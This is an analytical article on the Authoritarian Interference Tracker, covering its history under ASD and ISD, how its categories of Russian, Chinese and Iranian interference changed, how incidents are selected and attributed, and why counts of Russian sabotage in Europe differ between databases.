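# The Authoritarian Interference Tracker and the Alliance for Securing Democracy's research on foreign interference

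## What the tracker is and who has run it

The Authoritarian Interference Tracker is a public online database of incidents in which Russia, China or Iran reportedly interfered in democracies in Europe and North America. The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD), a research and advocacy group in Washington, launched it in December 2018 and ran it until the end of 2025. ASD then merged into the US arm of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), an organization that studies extremism, disinformation and hostile state activity. ISD released a rebuilt version of the tracker on July 29, 2026.

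The site has a searchable list of incidents. Each entry lists the responsible state, one or more target countries, a category such as "cyber operations", a date or span of dates, and links to the reporting behind it. On the front page of ISD's *Authoritarian Interference Tracker*, visitors can filter the list by type or location and click an incident to see its details and sources. In the 2018 version, visitors used a map to find incidents. Google Maps Mania's *Russia's Attack on the World's Democracies* (2018), a post on a blog about online maps, described clicking on a country to see every Russian incident recorded there.

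The total at the top of the page usually differs from the numbers in the charts. The total counts each incident once, while the charts count it once for every state, year and category it involves. A hacking campaign that ran from 2023 to 2025 therefore adds one to the total and one to each of three bars in a chart by year.

The target countries are the members of the European Union, NATO and the European Free Trade Association, the official candidates for EU membership, and Kosovo and Armenia, which have signaled that they intend to apply. ISD plans to add Australia and New Zealand. Ukraine is not included. ISD's *Methodology* acknowledges that Ukraine has been "ground zero" for this kind of activity but argues that the war makes it too hard to document each incident accurately. The omission is defensible, but any ranking of target countries drawn from the tracker leaves out what may well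 be the most heavily targeted one.

### Interference, and what it is not

In late 2024 the hacking group Z-Pentest got into the controls of a waterworks in a Danish town outside Copenhagen and changed the water pressure, and three pipes burst. The attack affected around 500 homes, 50 of which had no water for seven hours. Savoia and Sikora (2026), in *Louder and louder on the Western front*, ISD's own analysis of the new data, write that Russia's military intelligence agency, the GRU, founded, funded and directed the group.

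Z-Pentest is therefore a proxy, meaning a person or group that acts for a state without formally belonging to it. Proxies can be hackers, businesspeople, criminal gangs or someone who answered an advertisement on a messaging app. They are useful to a government mainly because it can deny knowing them. ISD defines the term broadly to include anyone acting on a government's behalf, under its direction, or in "material alignment" with it. The last phrase seems to cover groups that take no orders from the government.

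Denmark's Defense Intelligence Service later announced that Moscow had orchestrated the attack, according to The Independent's *Denmark blames Russia for 'destructive' cyberattacks ahead of elections*. That announcement is an attribution, meaning a public statement by a government, company, research body or news outlet that a state was responsible, or likely responsible, for an incident. The tracker relies entirely on attributions because its staff collect published reports and do not investigate the incidents themselves. An attribution is weaker than a court verdict, and intelligence services in particular often withhold their evidence.

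The Danish service also described the attacks as part of a Russian "hybrid war" against the West. A hybrid threat is hostile state activity short of open war that combines several means, such as hacking, propaganda, covert money and sabotage. One means can multiply the effect of another. Savoia and Sikora point out that hackers aligned with a state often publish evidence of their break-ins at power or water plants, hoping to spread panic. A burst pipe that disrupts one town's water for an afternoon can then alarm many people elsewhere.

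Foreign interference, the broadest of these terms, is a state's covert, deceptive or coercive action against another country's democratic institutions, processes or society. Most attempts by one state to influence another don't meet this definition. An ambassador who argues against sanctions in a newspaper column is practicing diplomacy. A government that hires a Washington firm to plead its case in Congress is lobbying, which is legal in the United States if the firm discloses its client by registering under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. In both cases the audience can find out who is speaking and discount the message accordingly. A state that interferes conceals that information or uses threats instead of persuasion.

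Lawful firms still appear in the tracker's entries. A registered lobbyist or a newswire that carried paid content may have played an unwitting part in an operation, and ISD cautions that being named in an entry is not in itself an accusation. It treats as interference actors only those identified in the underlying reporting as responsible or likely responsible.

In practice, the line between interference and ordinary activity is less clear than the definition suggests. When the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) added China to the tracker, its examples of information manipulation included a partnership between Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, and Ansa, the largest news agency in Italy. ASD reported that, under the agreement, Xinhua wrote or helped to write most of what Ansa published about China. ASD argued that such deals subvert a free press from inside. But a contract between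 two news agencies is very different from hacking a waterworks, and someone less worried about Beijing might have classified it as ordinary commerce.

### The founding of ASD

The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) started in July 2017 as a project of the German Marshall Fund of the United States (GMF), a Washington nonprofit founded in 1972 with a German endowment as a memorial to Marshall Plan aid. The last version of ASD's *Authoritarian Interference Tracker* attributes the group's creation to Russia's interference in the 2016 US presidential election. American intelligence agencies had by then expressed "high confidence" that Russia interfered on President Vladimir Putin's orders. *The Game Has Changed*, GMF's summary of an early briefing by ASD's founders, treats that finding as unprecedented.

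*Policy Blueprint for Countering Authoritarian Interference in Democracies* (Fly, Rosenberger and Salvo, 2018) describes the Russian operation. Its operatives hacked and leaked the emails of politicians and campaigns, attacked electoral infrastructure, and fed inflammatory material into American arguments to damage Hillary Clinton's campaign and raise Donald Trump's profile. The report opens with two groups of protesters facing each other in downtown Houston in May 2016. A Facebook group called "Heart of Texas" had called on one side to protest against the supposed Islamification of the state, and another, "United Muslims of America", had called on the other side to turn out. Neither the protesters nor the authorities knew that the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg whose staff posed as Americans online, ran both pages. If Russia's embassy had published the same opinions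 under its own name, it would have been engaging in public diplomacy.

The founders wanted to do more than explain 2016. Democracy Digest's *Alliance for Securing Democracy will counter information warfare* quotes a Washington Post report from the launch describing their plan for a "repository of information" on Russian political influence in the United States and Europe that analysts on both sides of the Atlantic could share. The tracker comes closest to that description of anything ASD went on to build. ASD's better-known tool, the Hamilton dashboard, followed social media accounts, and its first version, Hamilton 68, later drew heavy criticism. ASD told users that data from the second version, Hamilton 2.0, did not go into the tracker.

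Laura Rosenberger, who had been a foreign policy adviser to the Clinton campaign, became ASD's director. Jamie Fly, a former counselor to the Republican senator Marco Rubio, led it with her. German Marshall Fund's *'Alliance for Securing Democracy' Launches at GMF* emphasizes this pairing, understandably, because a group that accused Russia of helping the sitting president needed to avoid looking like part of the losing campaign. Fly recognized that the pairing would have limited effect, and remarked in the early briefing that many Republicans doubted Russia had anything to do with the election. Rosenberger later joined President Biden's National Security Council, and Laura Thornton took over as director in May 2021.

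A council of twelve former officials and policy specialists advised the group. They included Michael Chertoff, a former secretary of homeland security; Michael Morell, a former acting director of the CIA; Toomas Hendrik Ilves, a former president of Estonia; Michael McFaul, a former ambassador to Moscow; the conservative editor William Kristol; and Jake Sullivan, who had advised both Joe Biden and Clinton. Their names gave ASD standing in both parties but are little evidence of the quality of the tracker's data. Council members endorsed the 2018 policy report in their individual capacities, and Fly and colleagues noted that an endorsement did not mean approval of every finding. ASD credited experts in the target countries and a succession of interns, rather than the council, with compiling incidents.

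The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) says in its *Mission Statement* that its money came "primarily from philanthropic foundations and individual donors" and none of it from social media companies. The Hewlett Foundation's *German Marshall Fund of the United States* (2018) shows a grant of $600,000 over 24 months, from January 2018, for ASD's startup phase. The Hewlett Foundation's *German Marshall Fund of the United States* (2022) shows another $500,000 over 12 months. Both grants supported ASD as a whole, with no sum set aside for the tracker. Democracy Fund, another American foundation, records "continued support" on its grant page, *The German Marshall Fund of the United States*, without an amount or a date. No complete list of backers is public. ASD's list of major supporters for the 2023 fiscal year left out those who preferred not to disclose their giving.

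### From 400 Russian incidents to the ISD version

The Alliance for Securing Democracy announced in its newsletter of December 3, 2018, that the tracker would go online the next day. At launch, it covered only Russian interference, with over 400 incidents in 42 countries since 2000, the year Putin first became president. In an Axios article for the launch, *Growing Russian interference calls for coordinated response* (2018), Rosenberger used the data to argue that election meddling was one part of a much longer campaign, which had spread from fewer than 30 countries before November 2013 to all 42.

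ISD states on its website that ASD maintained the tracker "from 2017 to 2025", but the database did not become public until December 2018. The 2017 date most likely refers to the founding of ASD and the start of the data work. On the tracker's original dashboard page, ASD thanked interns for curating data over the previous 18 months. That passage mentions only Russia, so it probably dates from the launch, which would put the start of the interns' work in June 2017, within weeks of ASD's founding.

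Before adding a second country, the Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) revised its Russian entries. It renamed some categories, tightened its definitions, and removed cases of corruption and money laundering that had no clear link to interference in a democracy. ASD said these changes had only a slight effect on the total. It added China in 2021, with 165 incidents in 24 countries since 2006. The Chinese data start later and cover fewer countries than the Russian data, but a direct comparison would be misleading because ASD had been collecting Russian cases for years and had only just published its first Chinese ones.

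After that the database grew slowly. Etienne Soula, an analyst in Brussels, maintained it, and his undated staff profile, the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Etienne Soula*, gives its size as over 600 Russian and Chinese incidents. The incidents included at launch and the Chinese incidents added later already totaled more than 565. Unless the profile was badly out of date, ASD may have added a net few dozen entries after 2021, in years that included Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and a wave of sabotage across Europe. ASD also added a sixth category, for physical attacks, before the end.

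ISD (2025) announced the merger on December 4, 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026. The two organizations had already built a tool together for mapping Russian state propaganda networks, and had jointly studied pro-Beijing disinformation campaigns and how the Russian broadcaster RT evaded European restrictions. Sasha Havlicek, ISD's chief executive, presented the merger as a way to pool expertise at a time when the whole field "has been significantly weakened". In a farewell letter in the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *ASD and ISD-US Announce Merger*, ASD's managing director, David Salvo, wrote that the merger ended ASD as a formal initiative. Salvo, who had been deputy director in 2018, moved to ISD-US, so at least one person who remembered how the tracker worked went with it.

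The version that ISD (2026) released in July 2026 added Iran, a new interface and more than 290 incidents from 2022 onward. Savoia and Sikora attribute at least 188 of them to Russia, 57 to Iran and 49 to China. Comparing ISD's 290 incidents with ASD's 600 doesn't show how much interference took place, because ASD's total covered two states over more than two decades, while ISD's covers three states over four and a half years, under revised rules.

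At the July release, ISD wrote that it had overhauled the existing dataset, that the tracker was up to date from 2022, and that staff were still filling gaps from 2014 through 2021. It didn't say how many entries it had kept, rewritten or dropped. On its methodology page in mid-November 2026, ISD gave February 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, as the start of coverage. It explained that Western governments began to recognize hybrid threats around then and that public reporting of them became more common afterward. This start date excludes ASD's entries for incidents from 2000 to 2013. The 2016 election is within the tracker's range, but ISD was still filling gaps for that period at the July release.

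## The categories of interference and how they changed

ASD sorted the incidents in its tracker by "tool", meaning the kind of interference. ISD calls these categories "incident types". The tracker had five categories in 2018, six by the end of the ASD version and five in the ISD version, though not the same five as in 2018.

| Subject | ASD, 2018 | ASD, revised before adding China | ASD, probably from early 2025 | ISD, July 2026 |
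|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Cyberattacks | Cyber operations | Cyber operations | Cyber operations |
| Media | Information operations | Information manipulation | Information manipulation | Information operations |
| Money | Malign finance | Malign finance, now with support for parties and without unrelated corruption | Malign finance | Malign finance |
| Parties and groups | Political and social subversion | Civil society subversion | Civil society subversion | Political and civil society subversion |
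| Trade and investment | Strategic economic coercion | Economic coercion | Economic coercion | None |
| Violence and sabotage | None | None | Kinetic operations | Kinetic operations |

The Alliance for Securing Democracy first revised the categories while preparing to add China, because it wanted definitions that would fit governments other than Russia's. The revision came after March 2020, when *Conceptualizing Foreign Interference in Europe* (Berzina and Soula, 2020) still listed the five original tools.

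### Cyber operations and the espionage rule

The revised ASD version defined a cyber operation as probing or penetrating a network or device, either to steal, alter or collect data or to disrupt or damage institutions and erode confidence in them. ISD kept only the second purpose. Under its definition, hackers must aim either to interfere with critical infrastructure or to weaken trust in a country's democracy. One of its examples is the Iranian Revolutionary Guard's takeover of a remote water station in Pennsylvania.

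The theft of credit records from Equifax, one of the largest American credit reporting agencies, shows how much classification depends on the wording of the definition. The breach came to light in 2017. The Justice Department later charged four members of the Chinese military with it and put the number of American victims at about 145 million. ASD catalogued the theft as a Chinese cyber operation. It clearly meets ASD's definition because the hackers stole data and a government publicly named the state behind them. To explain the harm to democracy, ASD cited press reports that the records could help Chinese operatives find American officials in financial trouble, who might be open to bribery or blackmail.

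The Equifax theft would probably not qualify under ISD's rules. The hackers damaged no infrastructure, and they did not publish the records to embarrass anyone. In *Attorney General William P. Barr Announces Indictment of Four Members*, Barr cited the data's economic value and its uses for artificial intelligence and intelligence targeting, which are ordinary aims of espionage. ISD includes espionage only if it meets the definition of at least one incident type and was "deliberately in service of undermining a target country's democracy". The best argument for including Equifax is that Beijing could use the data to blackmail officials into serving its interests. But ISD considers the purpose of an operation, and blackmail is only a possible later use of the data. ISD's editors review borderline espionage cases individually, so they might decide to include it. If Equifax is absent from the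 new database, that would not show that they had rejected it, because ISD is still filling gaps in the years before 2022.

ISD gives two examples of spying that does qualify, both in preparation for violence. Lithuania charged 13 people over a Russian intelligence plot to murder two activists, and Iran told a Danish national to spy on Berlin's Jewish community for a potential attack. Savoia and Sikora also mention a cyberattack on Italian law enforcement to get information about Chinese people living in Italy. Like the Equifax hack, this was an attempt to steal data, but they treat it as part of Beijing's effort to control Chinese communities abroad.

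The narrower definition is likely to affect China more than Russia. ASD acknowledged that most of the hacks publicly attributed to China hit defense contractors, research organizations and private companies, and matched traditional ideas of cyber espionage. Many of those entries would probably not meet ISD's test. The change of definition alone could therefore explain a drop in Chinese cyber operations between the two versions.

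### Kinetic operations

A kinetic operation is the deliberate use of physical violence or disruption, or a credible threat of it, to undermine security, damage confidence in democratic government or destabilize a democratic society. ISD adopted this definition from ASD nearly unchanged.

ASD added the category late. It was not on the tracker page in April 2024, and the essay that introduced it, the German Marshall Fund's *Kinetic Operations Bring Authoritarian Violence to Democratic Streets*, is undated but contains references that point to early 2025. Before then, a poisoning did not clearly fit any of the tracker's categories, although Russian intelligence officers had already used nerve gas and radioactive material against their targets. The essay argues that Russia's methods changed after 2022, when European governments expelled large numbers of its diplomats. Moscow then hired proxies,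 including petty criminals who were not Russian, to start fires, vandalize cars and spray divisive symbols on buildings. These proxies need little training, and their connection to a government is hard to prove.

The essay's main example is the plot to kill Armin Papperger, chief executive of the German arms maker Rheinmetall, which supplies Ukraine with tanks and shells. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's entry, *Russia attempts to assassinate German CEO*, states that Western intelligence agencies exposed the plot in July 2024. The agencies did not do so openly. CNN broke the story, citing five unnamed American and Western officials, and the German government refused to comment, according to ABC News' *Germany says it won't be intimidated by Russian threats*. In January 2025, NATO official James Appathurai gave firmer confirmation, telling the European Parliament that the threats against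 Papperger were real, the Kyiv Independent reported.

The entry's title calls this an assassination attempt, though the reports describe a plan that intelligence services discovered in advance. The case still belongs in the category because a credible threat is enough. Its connection to democracy is less direct, since killing the head of an arms company looks like a way to slow deliveries to Ukraine and frighten other suppliers. But the definition also covers attacks meant to "undermine security", which makes it broader than ISD's definition of a cyber operation.

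Some physical attacks serve as propaganda. Shortly before Germany's election in February 2025, saboteurs filled the exhaust pipes of more than 270 cars with construction foam and left stickers promoting the Greens. Many people initially blamed climate activists. Savoia and Sikora write that Russian operatives had hired the saboteurs on social media to try to influence the vote. The case combines a kinetic operation, the vandalism, with an information operation, the false trail to the Greens.

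### Malign finance, subversion and cross-tagging

Malign finance is foreign state money that goes to parties, candidates, campaigns or influential people, usually by a route that hides its source. The payer is often a bank or businessperson who appears independent of the state. Most of the changes ASD made to its Russian data before adding China were in this category, because it removed the cases of ordinary corruption and money laundering.

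ISD added the word "illicit" to the definition. This could exclude payments that are hidden but legal, which are common in countries with weak rules on political money. Berzina and Soula had advised against making legality the core of a definition, since laws often lag behind the methods they are meant to control. One of ISD's examples, Russia evading sanctions by sending money to shell companies, also fits the new wording poorly, because on its own it sounds much like the financial crime that ASD had removed.

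Subversion means taking over or co-opting a movement, party, advocacy group or diaspora community by hidden or seditious means, in order to divide a society or influence its decisions. A government can set up a group that looks independent or put pressure on people who really are independent. ASD described Chinese "friendship" associations that cultivate politicians and businesspeople in Germany and Italy. It also cited Uyghurs and Tibetans in Ireland who feared that attending events critical of the Communist Party would cause trouble for their families in China. ISD's data includes a more recent case, in which the mayor of Arcadia, California, pleaded guilty in May 2026 to acting as an illegal foreign agent. According to the plea deal, she had circulated propaganda that Chinese officials approved.

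The boundary between these two categories has moved twice. In 2018, ASD grouped the subversion of political parties with that of social groups. In the revision, it decided that political subversion mostly consisted of giving parties and candidates money or in-kind help, so it moved those cases to malign finance and renamed the remaining category "civil society subversion". ISD then put parties and politicians back under subversion. It now lists Russian financing of political parties as an example of subversion, but its malign finance category also covers illicit funding of parties, so a secret payment to a party can belong to both.

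The tracker handles such overlaps by cross-tagging, or filing one incident under several categories. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Authoritarian Interference Tracker FAQ*, most incidents fit cleanly into one category, but many carry more than one tag.

One affair may fall into two categories, as in ASD's account of CEFC China Energy, a Chinese conglomerate. Vuk Jeremić, a former Serbian foreign minister, was president of the United Nations General Assembly in 2012 and 2013. In its essay on the China data, ASD wrote that he used this position to arrange meetings between a CEFC officer and African dignitaries in exchange for a consulting job. CEFC later gave him more money to help set up a think tank in Belgrade, which praised the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. ASD used the consulting job to illustrate malign finance and the think tank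 to illustrate civil society subversion.

The CEFC officer was Patrick Ho, a former Hong Kong official whom a New York jury convicted of bribing leaders in Chad and Uganda. The Justice Department dates the conviction to December 2018, so ASD's date of 2019 is wrong. Jeremić testified at the trial and said afterward that he had never witnessed "anything improper" from Ho, according to Fox Business' *Former UN president backs indicted Hong Kong businessman* (2018). Jeremić also produced a letter from the Justice Department stating that he was neither charged with nor accused of a crime.

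Jeremić testified that he opened doors for CEFC when he was its consultant, and the South China Morning Post reported that he got the job after he and Ho had become friends at the UN. ASD instead says that he arranged the meetings as president of the General Assembly, in return for the job. That would be an abuse of public office, whereas opening doors as a consultant would be ordinary, if unattractive, work for a former minister.

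The catalogue has two entries on the affair. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *CEFC donates to UN General Assembly President Vuk Jeremic* covers alleged donations during his UN term, and *CEFC help Vuk Jeremic establish a pro-Beijing think-tank in Serbia* covers what followed. They add two incidents to the overall total, where a single entry with two tags would have added one. ASD's definitions don't specify where one incident ends and the next begins, so the total depends partly on how staff chose to divide long stories. ASD also filed both entries under Serbia, although the harm it describes in the first is Chinese influence over human rights norms at the UN.

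### Information manipulation and state media

ASD defined information manipulation as the coordinated use of social or traditional media to distort public debate. This can mean spreading false or misleading material, hiding who is behind it, or suppressing information. In March 2020, for example, a Chinese foreign ministry official shared a video of Italians supposedly singing "Thank you China!" from their balconies after a delivery of medical supplies. Italian fact-checkers found that at least part of the video was doctored.

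The official openly worked for the Chinese government, and cases like this led ASD to rename the category. ASD thought "information manipulation" better described a field in which some operators use fake accounts and others use openly state-run media. In its view, both aim to manipulate public opinion in the target country. ISD has gone back to the name "information operations" but describes them as "often covert", so open ones can still qualify.

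Openness is supposed to separate diplomacy from interference. Berzina and Soula proposed two tests, intent and transparency, and wrote that an act may count as interference without meeting both. They cite Australia's simpler rule, under which foreign influence becomes unacceptable when it is "covert, coercive or corrupt". A state broadcaster that airs slanted news under its own name is none of these, so the case against it has to rest on intent, which is much harder to observe. ASD has a stronger case when it cites particular conduct, such as presenting forced confessions as real, which is deceptive no matter who owns the channel. In 2020 the British regulator sanctioned the China Global Television Network for broadcasting forced confessions and for biased coverage of the Hong Kong protests.

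The deal between Ansa and Xinhua is harder to judge. The two had worked together for years before they signed a new agreement during President Xi Jinping's visit to Rome in March 2019. ANSA (2019) announced that it would distribute a Xinhua news service in Italian, "clearly identified and separate" from its own work. But Ansa could also use items from that service in its own news service.

ASD's claim about Xinhua's share of Ansa's China coverage is based on an observation by Italian journalists that as many as 10 of 11 articles about China on Ansa's site in September 2020 were written by or with Xinhua. ASD called the observation anecdotal, and 11 articles from one month is a very small sample.

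*Friends and Enemies* (Schrader 2020), an ASD report on Chinese political interference, makes the more general argument against such deals. In 2016, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wrote that Western audiences reject anything from an official source, and recommended using foreign media and think tanks as go-betweens. Chinese officials call this "borrowing a boat to go to sea". Schrader accepts that newspapers usually label the Chinese supplements they print as paid content. But he objects that the supplements resemble the paper's own articles, and that the label doesn't reveal that the Communist Party's propaganda department controls the supplier. This is a reasonable objection to a vague label, but it applies less well to a feed that carries Xinhua's name, unless readers don't know what Xinhua is.

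Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, noted reports in August 2022 that Ansa had ended the arrangement. The Italian news site Decode39 quoted a campaigner who welcomed the end of the almost 25-year relationship. Another Italian agency, Italpress, signed with Xinhua in December 2025, according to Lingua Sinica, a publication on Chinese media. Italpress's website now has a section for Xinhua's articles. ISD would have to decide whether such openly labeled material misrepresents its origin. ISD's assurance that an entry does not accuse the newswires it names applies only if their part was "neither covert nor knowing", and an agency that signs a contract with Xinhua knows who its partner is.

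### Economic coercion

ASD defined economic coercion as the use of commercial or financial tools for foreign political purposes, "including to establish dependencies" that give a state influence later. The first part of this definition covers punishment and threats, while the second covers investment and is much more disputable.

China's restrictions on Norwegian salmon are a standard example of punishment. In October 2010, the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the Peace Prize to Liu Xiaobo, an imprisoned Chinese dissident. Norway's parliament appoints the committee, which does not answer to the government. China nevertheless froze relations with Norway, and its officials began stricter veterinary checks on Norwegian salmon. The checks took so long that fresh fish rotted in Chinese warehouses, industry officials told the Taipei Times (2011). *Between Beijing and a Hard Place* (Cooper, 2021),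 testimony by ASD's co-director to a congressional commission, cites industry figures showing that Norway's share of the Chinese salmon market fell from 92% to 29%. Relations did not recover until 2016.

ASD's essay overstates the measures when it says that China banned the salmon, since some fish still got through. Without a declared ban, Beijing could describe the checks as a matter of food safety, which made them difficult to challenge under trade rules. Kolstad (2016), in *Too big to fault*, compared Norway's actual exports with a projection of what they would have been without the measures. He estimated the loss in direct fish exports to China at between $125 million and $176 million from 2011 to 2013.

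Democracies also use economic pressure, and Schrader acknowledges that doing so for political ends is not objectionable in itself. He gives three reasons for treating China's version as different. Beijing doesn't act within a transparent legal regime, it usually doesn't admit what it is doing, and it often aims to silence public speech. Cooper's testimony weakens the first two. He told the commission that by late 2021 Chinese pressure had become far more explicit and legalistic, with blacklists and a law against complying with foreign sanctions. If secrecy were the problem, this would be an improvement. The third reason still holds and is the strongest, because punishing a country for a prize that a private committee awards is an attempt to control what people abroad may say.

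Investment is a weaker case. In 2016 a Chinese fund tried to buy Aixtron, a German maker of semiconductor equipment, soon after another Chinese company canceled an order and Aixtron's share price fell as a result. ASD pointed out that the bidder and the customer shared an investor, a national semiconductor fund controlled by Beijing. If the cancellation was meant to make Aixtron cheaper, the bid was deceptive. Berzina and Soula argue that citizens need to know who is behind such investments.

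ASD's other example, the 2018 purchase of the Slovenian appliance maker Gorenje by the Chinese state-owned company Hisense, involved no comparable secret. Two years later the Chinese ambassador called their cooperation "strategic" and, in the same interview, urged Slovenia not to follow the United States on 5G networks. A pro-Chinese interest group then warned that excluding the Chinese equipment maker Huawei could harm the relations that had brought investments like the Gorenje purchase. ASD concluded that the purchase had given Beijing a means of retaliation. That may be right, but almost any large foreign investment creates such a means, and ASD did not show that China had used this one. Allies also seek influence through economic and political ties. The foreword to a Council on Foreign Relations report by Kahler warns that their activities further blur the line between legitimate politics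 and interference.

ISD has dropped the economic coercion category and gives no reason in its methodology. This removes a large part of ASD's data on China, since Cooper counted 67 cases of Chinese economic coercion in the tracker over the previous decade. Some of these cases could fit ISD's definition of information operations, which includes "intentionally suppressing information". In 2019, after the general manager of the Houston Rockets posted support for protesters in Hong Kong, Chinese state television stopped showing National Basketball Association games and online shops removed Rockets merchandise. ASD filed this as economic coercion, but Schrader discussed it as an attempt to suppress criticism. An editor could include it as an information operation, and perhaps a future case like the salmon one, but the purchase of an appliance factory would not fit any of ISD's categories.

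## How incidents are selected and what the counts can show

An event that fits one of ISD's categories enters the tracker only if software finds a report of it and human reviewers approve it. ISD's automated systems continuously check government, media and company sources in several languages. AI models score each new article on whether it is relevant, whether it attributes the activity to a state, and which category it fits. The software then combines articles about the same event into one record of the states, targets, dates, tactics and names involved, and merges close duplicates.

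An article must pass three tests to become a candidate. It must credibly attribute the activity to the Russian, Chinese or Iranian state or to a proxy. The target must be a country the tracker covers. The activity must fit one of the tracker's categories and be intended to undermine the target's democratic institutions, processes or society, which rules out ordinary crime that happens to involve a state. The AI classifier applies these tests first, and editors then apply them again. An editor can approve a candidate, defer it, archive it as out of scope or reject it, and a reviewer confirms publication. ISD also requires at least two independent sources of attribution.

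ISD promises to acknowledge requests for corrections within two working days and to give a substantive answer within ten. If it corrects or withdraws an entry, it adds a note with the date and nature of the change.

ISD's methodology gives no error rates for the AI step. Editors can remove irrelevant articles that the classifier lets through, but they will probably never see relevant ones that it discards. ISD could estimate how often this happens by having editors read a random sample of discarded articles in each language, since a model that works well on English news may do worse on Latvian. Merging could also wrongly combine two arson attacks in one city in the same week into a single record.

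ASD did this work by hand, with help from its interns and country experts, using reports in eight languages. It required credible public attribution but published no minimum number of sources. ISD's methodology doesn't mention country experts. This could matter, because a specialist may know that a supposedly independent newspaper has a Russian backer even when the article under review doesn't mention it. But software can check far more sources every day than a few analysts and interns.

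The Alliance for Securing Democracy (ASD) described its data as a "large, representative subset" of Russian interference. The subset can't have been representative in the statistical sense, because nobody has a full list of covert operations to sample from. ASD chose entries as examples of methods, so the number in each category partly reflected what its staff thought worth illustrating.

### The German car case

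The sabotage of cars before Germany's 2025 election is a difficult case for these tests. In December 2024, police on a routine patrol in Schönefeld, just outside Berlin, found foam cartridges and foam guns in a van carrying three men, according to the German broadcaster DW, which cited the magazine Der Spiegel. Soon afterward, 43 car owners reported blocked exhaust pipes. Urbancik (2025) reported for Euronews that the saboteurs struck in four German states and used stickers showing the Greens' candidate for chancellor, Robert Habeck, with the slogan "Be greener".

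The case meets the target requirement because Germany belongs to both the EU and NATO. It also fits a category, since the saboteurs did physical damage and left a false trail. The remaining requirement is a deliberate attempt to undermine democracy. LKZ's *Geldstrafen und Arbeitsstunden für Bauschaum-Attacken* (2026) reports that a court in Ulm convicted three people aged 18 to 22 on October 5, 2026, and that they received fines and community work. The judge concluded that the attacks were also directed against democracy, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Urteil im Bauschaum-Prozess* (2026). If the three acted for money and never asked what was behind the job, as the newspaper's headline suggests, the political purpose belonged to whoever paid them.

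Attribution is the hardest test for an incident to meet. In a case of car vandalism in Germany, an Agence France-Presse report, *Germany fears Russia link in car vandalism blamed on climate activists* (Khera, 2025), credited Der Spiegel with the news that security services suspected Moscow. Nine days later, Green members of the Baden-Württemberg state parliament submitted a motion about the sabotage that also relied on Der Spiegel (Hildenbrand, Geugjes et al., 2025). ASD's own entry, *Russia hires vandalizers ahead of German federal election*, cites the magazine too, and adds that one suspect said a Russian user of the messaging app Viber had promised about $104 per car.

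Several publications named Russia, but they may all have relied on the same officials talking to the same magazine. ISD requires independent sources but doesn't define independence. A strict editor would want a second body, such as a prosecutor's office, to name Russia publicly.

The trial did not settle who had ordered the attacks. Litschko's *Prozess gegen mutmaßliche Wegwerfagenten* (2026) reports that one defendant's lawyer told the court his client still didn't know. According to the summary of ntv's *Mutmaßliche "Wegwerf-Agenten" verurteilt* (2026), much points to a secret client in Russia, but there is no proof.

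The incident can probably stay in the tracker because ISD accepts attributions that call a state "likely responsible", although a suspicion is arguably weaker than that. But before the trial, Savoia and Sikora stated as fact that Russian government operatives had hired the saboteurs, a firmer claim than the public evidence supports.

Courts sometimes name the state behind a plot. *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russia parcel plot* (Muller, 2026) reports that in August 2026, judges in Stuttgart sentenced a Ukrainian man to one year and three months in prison for posting parcels with GPS trackers to Ukraine to scout sabotage targets for Russian secret services. They acquitted two other defendants. If ISD waited for findings like this, the tracker would be much smaller and badly out of date, since the car case took almost two years to reach a verdict. ISD's lower standard is reasonable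 for a tool meant to follow current threats, but it makes some wrong entries likely.

The dating of the car case also affects the charts. The sabotage took place in December 2024, but ASD dated its entry February 2025, when the suspicion became public, and Savoia and Sikora also use February. A chart by year would therefore show the incident a year late. The 270 cars count as one incident, but ISD splits the charts by state, year and category, so the incident could appear more than once. If an editor dated the sabotage from December 2024 to February 2025 and filed it as both a kinetic and an information operation, it would add one to the total but appear under two years and two categories.

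### Five counts of Russian physical attacks

Several organizations count Russian physical attacks in Europe, and their totals differ widely. Savoia and Sikora report two kinetic operations in 2022 and 60 from the start of 2024 to July 2026. ICCT, a counterterrorism research center in The Hague, compiles incident data with the think tank GLOBSEC. Its *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) reports 151 incidents from February 2022 to February 2026. Redstall's *Acts of sabotage linked to Russia surge in Europe* (2025) reports that the Associated Press counted 145 sabotage incidents over nearly the same period.

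The highest figure is the 190 suspected incidents mapped in *Testing the waters* (2025) by ACLED, a nonprofit that records political violence around the world. The lowest annual figures, apart from ISD's for 2022, come from *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, a report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

| Source | Period | Incidents | What counts | Evidence required |
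|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISD | 2022; 2024 to July 2026 | 2; 60 | Physical violence or disruption, or a credible threat of it | Two independent sources of attribution |
| ICCT and GLOBSEC | February 2022 to February 2026 | 151 | Sabotage, arson, vandalism and plots, with some scouting and propaganda stunts | Confident attribution to the Kremlin |
| ACLED | January 2022 to April 2025 | 190 | Damage, serious disruption and suspicious surveillance | One credible source reporting a suspicion |
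| CSIS | 2022; 2023; 2024 | 3; 12; 34 | Attacks and plots with actual or intended physical effects | Three credible sources, plus expert review |

The different time periods do not explain the gap between ISD's and ICCT's counts. Savoia and Sikora give no figure for 2023, but their 60 incidents are less than half of ICCT's total, even though they cover 31 months, including five months after ICCT's data end.

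Differences in definition explain more of the variation between the counts. ACLED's 190 incidents include 59 drone overflights and 15 cases of spying, which would not normally meet ISD's definition of a kinetic operation. ICCT includes a case in which Polish authorities accused five people of photographing infrastructure, hanging posters and painting graffiti for Russian intelligence. ISD would exclude the photography unless it was deliberately used to undermine Polish democracy. CSIS leaves out most cyberattacks and all disinformation but includes GPS jamming and the sending of migrants across borders.

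The databases may also divide events differently. In late 2022, two waves of parcels were sent in Europe. At least six flammable parcels went to addresses in Spain, including those of government officials and an arms producer, and at least nine parcels of blood and animal parts reached Ukrainian diplomatic missions across Europe. ACLED's table counts each parcel separately. ISD lists only two Russian kinetic operations for all of 2022, so it either treated each wave as a single incident or left out at least some of the parcels.

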